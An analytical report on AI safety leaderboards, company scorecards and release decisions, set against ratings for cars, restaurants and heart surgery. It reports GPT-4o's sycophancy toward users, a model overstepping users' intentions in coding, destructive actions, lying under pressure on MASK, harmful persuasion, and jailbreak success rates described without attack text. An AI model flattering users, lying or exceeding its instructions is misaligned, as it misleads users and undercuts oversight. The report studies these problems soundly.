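Company grades depend on expert judgement, but a model leaderboard can put every model through the same test. MLCommons' AILuminate does this with graded ratings for chat systems. In July 2026 FAR.AI launched a narrower ranking that aims to measure how hard it is to get a model to help reliably with weapons or cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

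The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks, mostly adapted from public material. Software put 1,000 of them together at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500. The researchers tried the attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The full test had 72 requests in each area, and only attacks that passed two smaller rounds reached it. The researchers called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in one area.

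They then estimated how much someone with their software would have to spend to find such an attack by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
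| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cost varied by a factor of more than 200. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 counted as universal, so the tester needed little searching to find one. Business customers can understand a price more easily than an attack success rate. Using a common set of attacks also avoids the mismatches that Chouldechova and colleagues found between jailbreaking studies.

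A model with a zero in the table may still be vulnerable. If three in every 1,000 random attacks of this kind worked on Claude Fable 5, the researchers would have had about a 5% chance of finding none. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful. The automated judge missed some successes, including a third of those in biology, so the counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues assessed whether replies were relevant and usable but not whether they were accurate, so the results do not show how much real help an attacker would get.

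FAR.AI, a non-profit that had raised over $30 million to expand its work, does not compete with the companies it ranks, but it has ties to them. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how its staff had worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards. Testers who have helped to fix a company's product may judge the next version more kindly, though working on the safeguards can also teach them where those safeguards fail. The ranking uses the same attacks on every model, which limits the room for favouritism.

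FAR.AI also sent the companies an uncensored version of its report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their security. This resembles the notice Buolamwini and Gebru gave the makers of facial analysis software.

### Where the rankings disagree

A developer can do well on one of these rankings and badly on another. The table compares two company scorecards from December 2025 with scores for the same companies' models a month earlier. The model scores come from AIR-BENCH, the test of prohibited requests, and HELM Safety, a collection of five tests. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gathered the scores from both benchmarks for its index. The best possible score on each benchmark is 1.

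| Company | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | AIR-BENCH | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Google | 41 | C | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Meta | 31 | D | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− | 0.79 | Not tested |
| xAI | 14 | D | 0.40 | 0.84 |

OpenAI led on both model benchmarks but ranked behind Anthropic and Google on transparency. Alibaba's model ranked third on AIR-BENCH, ahead of Google's and Meta's, yet the company received the lowest grade on the AI Safety Index. Both can be true because a company can train its model to refuse prohibited requests without publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. IBM scored 95 on the Transparency Index, but the AI Safety Index doesn't cover it.

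The seven companies' rankings on transparency and on AIR-BENCH have a correlation of 0.61, which suggests some agreement, although seven companies are too few to be sure. Most of the agreement comes from Anthropic, which does well on everything, and xAI, which does badly. The columns are also not fully independent, because the panel for the AI Safety Index sees both sets of model scores before it grades current harms.

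No single ranking shows that a company is the safest overall, and because the rankings disagree, a company can mention whichever one makes it look best. The disagreement is still useful to someone with a specific question. A bank worried about prohibited requests should look at the model, while a regulator deciding whether to trust a company's promises may care more about its governance.

Average scores can also hide important differences between models. Models from the six companies with HELM Safety results averaged between 0.84 and 0.98. On four of the five tests, scores were close to the maximum, and the best and worst models were no more than 0.08 apart. On the fifth, HarmBench, which measures resistance to attack, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.40. Weighting all five tests equally reduced this gap of 0.58 to 0.14. Because most people read the leaderboard by its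 average, a developer that trails on HarmBench faces less pressure from it.

### Signs of competition on safety

If safety rankings worked as supporters hope, developers would try to overtake each other and advertise their success. The best evidence of a response comes from another FAR.AI benchmark, which tests how often models agree to persuade people to accept harmful ideas. FAR.AI says that disclosing the benchmark and testing GPT-5 led OpenAI and Google to make fixes that improved GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is stronger evidence than a better score because it links a measurement to particular changes at named companies. But it is FAR.AI's own account of its influence, and a private warning might have had the same result without a public benchmark.

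The change did not last at Google. When FAR.AI repeated the test for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted harmful persuasion less than 10% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, which reversed the improvement in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may have fixed one version without making the behaviour part of how it tests and trains the next. A developer that had changed its priorities would be less likely to lose the gain in its next model. Anthropic's models also improved, although FAR.AI does not list the company among those that made fixes. Some of OpenAI's progress might therefore have happened anyway.

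Developers use safety to sell their products, but mostly in general terms, as IBM and OpenAI do. Even when Anthropic cited an external test for prompt injection, it compared Mythos 5.1 only with its own earlier models. One member of the AI Safety Index panel warned against companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. A company could advertise a small lead on a minor harm while having done nothing about a severe one.

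The hundredfold gap on FAR.AI's leaderboard does not show that safety competition is working, because the gap existed before the leaderboard appeared in July 2026. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in the two leaders' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues trace the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work, beginning with defences that Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, so the leaderboard could not have caused them.

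A wide gap could even be evidence against the idea that rankings change behaviour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that every weakness FAR.AI found is of a known type, with an existing defence that other companies already use. If xAI and Google had felt strong pressure to match their rivals, they could have closed much of the gap. Finding out whether the ranking creates that pressure would require a second round of testing. Even then, a narrower gap would be weak evidence by itself, because the companies at the bottom have the most room for improvement and might have improved without a ranking.

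xAI shows how hard this is to judge. Before the leaderboard appeared, it had already removed one weakness between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four areas the newer model did no better or did worse. So xAI could improve in one area without a public ranking, and any later gain has to be larger or broader than this to suggest that the ranking made a difference.

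A later xAI model, Grok 4.7 High, ranks third on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* with a score of 93.31, behind two Anthropic models, the better of which scored 98.00. F5, which sells security products, uses a different test from FAR.AI's, so this result does not show that xAI has closed the gap that FAR.AI found. If xAI did strengthen its safeguards after July 2026, it could have been responding to FAR.AI's ranking or to its business customers. It could also have added safeguards that were already in development when FAR.AI published its results, as IBM said it had done with its facial analysis software.

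## Published safety ratings in other industries

Company scorecards for AI date only from 2023, so there has been little time to see what they change. Cars, restaurants and hospitals have had published ratings for much longer, and researchers have had time to compare places with ratings to places without them. Ratings changed behaviour in all three industries, but they did not always make people safer.

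### Crash tests

The United States and Europe have New Car Assessment Programmes, which crash-test new cars and award them up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, began its own ratings in 1995 to fill gaps in government testing. It grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

In the first crash test run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 40% of the car's front hit a barrier. By 2016, no model had scored below good on this test for more than four years, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). IIHS had added a harder test in 2012, in which only 25% of the front hits the barrier at 40 miles an hour, as when the corner of a car strikes a tree. The impact misses most of the structure that protects people in a head-on crash. At first most models scored marginal or poor, according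 to IIHS in Cars.com's *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*.

Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. Carmakers most often strengthened the passenger compartment, sometimes with a few extra millimetres of metal. No other organisation ran this test, so the changes are hard to explain except as a response to the rating.

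IIHS tested only the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver but many have no passenger. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Did the two sides look alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Good | Yes |
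| Buick Encore (2015) | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Good | Marginal | No |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Good | Marginal | Yes |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Good | Poor | No |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the passenger door opened. IIHS's *Small overlap front*, the RAV4's rating page, says that in later model years Toyota reinforced the driver's side but not the passenger's. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides but were also much weaker on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger materials only on the side IIHS had been testing. The other three cars had similar structures on both sides. The Encore lost marks because the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

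IIHS also put the RAV4 through the older 40% test on the passenger's side, and it did well enough for a good rating. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, explained that countries where drivers sit on the right already run that test on that side, so a carmaker selling worldwide has reason to strengthen both sides. Of the two crashes, the RAV4's passenger side was therefore weak only in the one that nobody had been testing on that side, as the multi-task model of incentives predicts.

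The result does not mean that the driver-side test made passengers worse off. Toyota did not change the passenger side, and IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. But buyers could not tell from the good rating how well the vehicle protected a front-seat passenger, and more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

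IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made the result count towards its top safety award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs did, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs 'Good' After Crash Tests* (2018), though these weren't necessarily the models that had done badly in 2016. IIHS had said in June 2016 that it might start such ratings, so carmakers had more than a year to prepare.

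Laboratory crash tests are useful only if their results predict what happens in real crashes. Crash records generally show lower death rates in cars with better ratings, but researchers making this comparison have to account for each car's weight and age and its driver's habits.

### Restaurant grade cards

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to make restaurants display their latest health inspection result in the window. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had known little about the results.

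Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), followed 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. The county introduced hygiene grade cards in 1998, but its cities made them compulsory at different times and inspectors visited restaurants at random, so for much of that year some restaurants had a card and others didn't. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had not affected its revenue. With the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. An A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to the average restaurant.

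Inspectors also seem to have become more lenient. After the cards arrived, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have got 89. Jin and Leslie used hospital records to check whether kitchens had really become cleaner. They estimated that compulsory cards cut admissions for food-related illness by 20%, compared with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive illnesses.

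This became one of the most influential findings in favour of published ratings. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader came to doubt it while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, because hospital admissions varied too much for such a trial to detect a 20% change reliably. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) extended Jin and Leslie's hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added the illness reports that Californian law requires from doctors and laboratories.

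Data covering a longer period showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history struck the south of the state just before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grade cards. The outbreak peaked around 1994, and its main source seems to have been a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling when the cards were introduced, and they fell at least as fast in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

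| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards introduced in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the southern Californian counties outside Los Angeles, none of which had changed its grading policy during those years. The model showed an "effect" of grading about as large as the one in Los Angeles. They also found that the model wrongly assumed the same trend for food-related and other digestive illnesses outside Los Angeles. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

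In their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the change did not differ significantly from that in the rest of southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and that a local policy should have worked first in Los Angeles, but admissions fell across the region at the same time. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, since the decline began about four years before the first card.

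Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers responded to the cards. It is much less certain that the food became safer. Without the illness result, the main evidence comes from inspectors' records, which make it hard to tell whether kitchens became cleaner or inspectors became more lenient. According to Transparency Policy, a website about disclosure rules, Ho also found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring between inspectors in New York.

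### Report cards for heart surgery

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. The states adjusted the rates so that hospitals with sicker patients wouldn't look worse. But surgeons know things about their patients that the adjustment leaves out, so they can still improve a published rate by turning away people who seem likely to die.

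Earlier researchers had found dramatic improvements among patients who had bypass surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, pointed out that such studies miss the patients whom surgeons refuse. Dranove and colleagues used the records of elderly Americans in Medicare, the public insurance programme, who had a heart attack or bypass surgery between 1987 and 1994, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack, so the heart attack records include people who might have needed surgery, whether or not they got it.

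They found that bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill than those elsewhere, judging by hospital spending on them in the previous year. Heart attack patients did not become less ill. More of them had bypass surgery, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients. The results looked very different depending on whom the researchers counted:

| Group | Change after report cards |
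|---|---|
| Patients who had bypass surgery | Deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point |
| Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before | Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points, from a base of 9.4% |
| The same heart attack patients | Repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5% |

A hospital's published death rate can improve while its patients do worse. Suppose 80 of a hospital's 100 patients have a 2% chance of dying if they have surgery. The other 20 are sicker in ways that the state's risk adjustment misses, and have a 10% chance of dying with surgery and a 20% chance without it. If the hospital operates on all 100, it should expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6%. If it refuses to operate on the sicker patients, its published rate falls to 2%, but expected deaths among the 100 rise to 5.6.

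In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. But the cards also led more of the sicker patients to teaching hospitals, which were probably better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, overall, the cards had raised costs and left patients worse off, at least in the short run. Their data cover at most the first four years, so they can't show whether hospitals later improved.

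### How AI ratings compare

Four conditions seem to matter in these cases: an independent tester, a stable test, buyers who look at the result, and an outcome that someone can check. AI ratings meet all four less well than car ratings do.

IIHS has good reason to test honestly, because the insurers that fund it pay when people get hurt. It does not run every test itself. For the passenger-side test, IIHS (2017) said it would accept a carmaker's own results if the model already had a good driver-side rating and the company followed the IIHS procedure and supplied video and data. IIHS staff would assign the rating and occasionally repeat a test. AI developers do most of their own testing, and they choose which tests to run and which results to publish. They could instead run a shared test and submit complete records to an outside group, which would repeat some of the tests. The group would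 need the developers' permission to repeat tests, since many restrict benchmarking in their terms of service.

Changing a test can easily hide a real improvement in the product or create the appearance of one. In Los Angeles, a July 1997 revision of the restaurant inspection rules raised scores by about eight points, nearly twice the estimated effect of the grade cards, presumably without making kitchens any cleaner. IIHS has run its driver-side small overlap test since 2012. When it updated its side-impact test in 2021, it kept the original in use until 2022.

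AI tests change much faster. Only nine of the 100 questions in the Foundation Model Transparency Index stayed the same in 2025, and Artificial Analysis replaced its hallucination test after 11 months. AI testers have a better reason to change their tests than restaurant inspectors do. An AI developer that knows the questions can train its model on the answers, whereas a carmaker that knows exactly how a crash test works still has to build a car that survives it. Testers could still run the old and new questions on the same models for a while, to show how much of a change in scores came from changing the test.

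Ratings also need to reach people when they are choosing. Diners in Los Angeles saw the card before they walked in. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell 12% relative to those for higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to get another. A business choosing an AI model normally has to look for safety scores in a system card or on a separate website.

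Diners and car buyers also use ratings to judge risks to themselves. If a dirty kitchen made only the neighbours ill, an A in the window would probably have been worth much less than $15,000 a year. A hallucination rate resembles an ordinary hygiene grade, since the customer suffers from the errors. A score for resistance to weapons requests is closer to a grade for the kitchen that harms the neighbours, since the harm would fall mainly on other people.

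Outcome data is the hardest condition for AI to meet. Dranove and colleagues could detect the harm to sicker patients because Medicare kept records of patients who had not had surgery. Even good records may not settle a question quickly. Nearly 15 years passed before anyone re-examined the Los Angeles illness finding, and one outbreak can hide the effect of a policy. In 2014 salmonella from a single poultry company hospitalised about 186 Californians, nearly a fifth of the number the state would expect from all food-related illness in a year.

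AI has no records as complete as these. Outsiders can't count the crimes a chat model has helped with or find out what happened to people whose harmless questions it refused. Those people are in the same position as the patients whom surgeons turned away. If a model refuses a harmless medical question, the user may rely on worse advice, and the over-refusal rate doesn't measure any resulting harm.

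Ratings for AI also go out of date sooner than ratings for cars. IIHS's passenger-side rating for the RAV4 applied to every version from 2013 to 2018. FAR.AI published its ranking of safeguards in July 2026 with results for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 that September. Developers can also change a filter, or replace the model behind a product's name, without telling customers. Restaurant kitchens can change without customers knowing too, and Los Angeles inspectors visited each restaurant about twice a year, mostly at random times. AI ratings would need to be repeated at least that often to stay accurate.

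Rapid change could also make ratings more useful, because an AI developer can respond to a bad score by adding a filter within weeks, while a carmaker may have to wait for the next redesign. But improvements can disappear just as quickly. Google's improvement on harmful persuasion disappeared between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

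## Release decisions in which a safety measurement was at stake

Releases are easier to study than changes in a company's rating, which can happen for reasons outsiders never see. A release is a single decision with a date, and in a few cases the developer has described what it measured beforehand. Some developers never measured the harm that mattered, while others measured it and released the model anyway because they gave more weight to something else. A measurement changed a developer's priorities only if it decided the outcome. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have reason to present their choices favourably.

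### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. By 28 April OpenAI was withdrawing the update.

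OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had passed most of the company's usual checks. Tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with users who set out to do harm. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress.

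Some of the expert staff who tried out an update to GPT-4o before OpenAI launched it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and Ren and colleagues had used such a test in 2024. The company launched the update on the basis of good test results despite the staff's unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

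OpenAI had therefore not measured the sycophancy, and its A/B test was badly suited to finding it. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating. A user who enjoys flattery will rate it highly both in training and in the test, so the test can't correct the mistake.

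The reversal followed a weekend of watching usage and user feedback, and was not prompted by a benchmark. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It seems to have kept the first promise, since its system card for GPT-5, released that August, covered sycophancy. The second is harder to check. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 despite finding that it overstepped users' intentions in coding more often than GPT-5.5. The release was consistent with the promise, which was to weigh such problems, not to block every model that had one. But it shows that measuring a harmful behaviour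 doesn't guarantee that a bad result will stop a launch.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025 after measuring a decline in safety. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares the model with its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on automated tests. A positive number in the first three rows means the new model broke Google's content policies more often. In the last row, it means the model improved.

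| Test | April preview | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations in replies to text | +4.1 points | +8.7 points |
| Policy violations across several languages | −0.5 points | +1.6 points |
| Policy violations in replies to images | +9.6 points | +12.9 points |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 points | +33.5 points |

The model's performance scores had risen sharply. It answered 82.8% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, compared with 60.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems rose from 27.5% to 72.0%. However, its accuracy on SimpleQA fell by three percentage points.

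Google says it had trained the model to follow instructions better, which made it more willing to answer prompts that earlier models had wrongly refused. Staff who reviewed the flagged replies concluded that nearly all were either false alarms or not egregious. The real violations were mostly sexual or hateful material that users had explicitly asked for, often for creative work such as historical fiction.

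A separate team inside Google also tested the model, using prompts that the developers never saw, and found that it was about as safe as its predecessor. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council, which made the release decisions, reviewed these results, so it may have had good evidence that the decline was harmless. Outsiders can't judge whether it did, because Google published only the changes in its scores. An increase of 8.7 points could be a rise from 1% to 9.7% or from 30% to 38.7%.

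Google measured the harm and still gave up some protection in exchange for fewer refusals, much as Anthropic did between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The general release also did worse than the preview on all three violation tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a poor score leads a developer to fix the problem before the full launch. Publishing the result at least let outsiders see this trade-off.

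Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that this later model in the same line had fewer text violations than Gemini 3 Flash, by 3.9 points, and fewer multilingual violations, by 2.6, while the image result didn't change. Google had also added a test for unjustified refusals, which can increase when a developer reduces violations. But because each card compares a model with a recent predecessor, the two cards don't show whether Google has recovered the protection it gave up in 2025.

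The 2026 card also says that the model met "required launch thresholds" for child safety. Such a threshold could decide a release, but Google does not state the thresholds in the card.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, xAI published a new version of its safety framework with a numerical limit on dishonesty. The limit applied to MASK, a public benchmark that elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures it to contradict them. xAI would accept a model for release if the model lied in fewer than half of the cases.

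Critics considered this limit far too lenient. A model that lied 49% of the time on MASK would pass, and a limit affects a release only if a model the company wants to release might exceed it. In xAI's defence, MASK is designed to pressure models into lying, so the rate in ordinary conversations should be much lower. But xAI used the limit as its test for loss of control, the risk that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. A model could be honest under this kind of pressure and still be hard to control.

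The expert panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI listed safeguards such as filters and safety training, but didn't say which of them it would apply after a bad result.

The same revision weakened other promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the August version with one from February. xAI had committed to letting outsiders test its safeguards, but now said only that it "may" show unredacted documents to approved testers. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations to "may notify".

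xAI was one of the few companies to state a threshold in numbers, but its case shows that a precise number isn't enough. xAI measured the harm, but set a limit so loose that the measurement was unlikely to decide anything.

### Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities" in the system card. The model could find previously unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute reports that it found thousands of such flaws across nearly every major operating system and web browser, sometimes for less than $50 per run. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave access to a limited set of partners, including Amazon's cloud business, to find and fix weaknesses.

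Mythos Preview's performance scores and most of its ordinary safety scores supported releasing it. It did much better on many benchmarks than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the system card, it resisted misuse more than twice as well as its predecessors and took destructive actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for a model two generations earlier. A leaderboard based on such safety scores would have ranked it among the safest models available. Anthropic held it back because of what it could do if misused, which only a dangerous-capability evaluation measures.

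Mythos Preview solved every exercise in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, so the test could no longer measure how far ahead it was. Its success at finding real flaws was probably more persuasive.

Some security experts doubted that the model was dangerous enough to justify the restriction. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. Saying that a model is too powerful to sell is good advertising, but outside tests can help check whether Anthropic had grounds for the claim.

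*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. However, the institute could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn noted in a news report on the tests.

The most thorough outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, gathered all the public evidence its researchers could find in June 2026. They concluded that the improvement in writing attacks was real and large, putting the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend. They were less sure that it was much better at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing had produced a burst of newly reported flaws while its partners were also spending far more on looking for them.

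This mixed verdict supports the restriction more than it might seem to, because the clearest improvement was in writing working attacks, which criminals need. But the benefit of waiting was temporary. By mid-May, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reported that third-party tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding bugs and writing attacks. Epoch AI's researchers, however, put Mythos Preview well ahead of the ordinary GPT-5.5 at writing attacks, so the two comparisons may concern different versions of OpenAI's model.

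This is the only one of the four cases in which a safety measurement was decisive. Anthropic normally sells its models, but after it had the results it gave up general sales of its best one, which meets the test for the most costly of the four steps of changed priorities. The results that mattered were Anthropic's own, and it published them only when it announced the decision, so the case shows that measuring a danger can change a release but leaves open whether publishing the measurement can.

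In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a related model with added safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's latest Sol model later faced similar restrictions. Government officials, too, were reacting to a dangerous capability.

### Safety frameworks in practice

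Safety frameworks are supposed to establish, before a company is under pressure to launch, how test results will affect its decisions. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but not because of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Comments on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quote the system card's statement that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. Anthropic had rewritten the policy six weeks earlier. According to GovAI, the earlier version listed hacking as an ability under active assessment, and the new one removed the references to hacking without explanation.

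One commenter took this as a sign that Anthropic had been more careful than its rules required, and objected to the view that the policy had failed to control a dangerous release. Both views could be right, because a company that voluntarily restricts one model can still choose to release the next, and outsiders can't predict that decision from the framework.

The same policy had worked better in an earlier case. It required stronger protections once a model could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed more accurate filters to meet this requirement and introduced them in May 2025. It added the protections as a precaution, without being certain that a model had crossed the threshold. This is the company's own account, but FAR.AI also traced the strongest safeguards on its leaderboard partly to the defences Anthropic introduced that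 month. The measurement and the promise made in advance together seem to have directed engineers towards safety work.

Most frameworks commit companies to much less. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

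The companies' frameworks were weakest in their link to decisions. No company scored 25% or more for defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they wrote about pausing, and left the final choice to senior executives. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, however, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice.

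The law may even encourage vagueness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a company's lawyers have reason to prefer vague promises, which are harder to break.

### Weakened pledges to pause

The most demanding promise in a safety framework is to stop developing or releasing models if the company can't make them safe enough. According to the Future of Life Institute's panel, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises by July 2026.

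| Company | What changed | Reason or justification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In February 2026 it removed its general promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards | A company that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace |
| OpenAI | Its April 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards in the light of other developers' releases | Other companies' systems already create some of the risk |
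| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 of its framework lets it justify a release by comparing the added risk with competitors' models | It says it balances safety with innovation, but gave no clear reason for the change |
| Meta | The panel says that it retreated from its pause commitments | Its thresholds focus on harms that its model would newly make possible |

Anthropic gave the fullest explanation, citing the ambiguity of its test results and a shift in American policy towards competitiveness and growth. It also concluded that it could not meet some of the later requirements alone. One of them might have meant protecting its models from the most capable state hackers, which a report by the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible".

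The new policy still includes a promise to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its rivals and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. Otherwise, Anthropic promises to publish regular risk reports and work towards public, non-binding safety goals.

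GovAI points out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the 2024 version let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI's researchers had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They first reacted badly to the change, then concluded that an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they worried that others would use it as an excuse.

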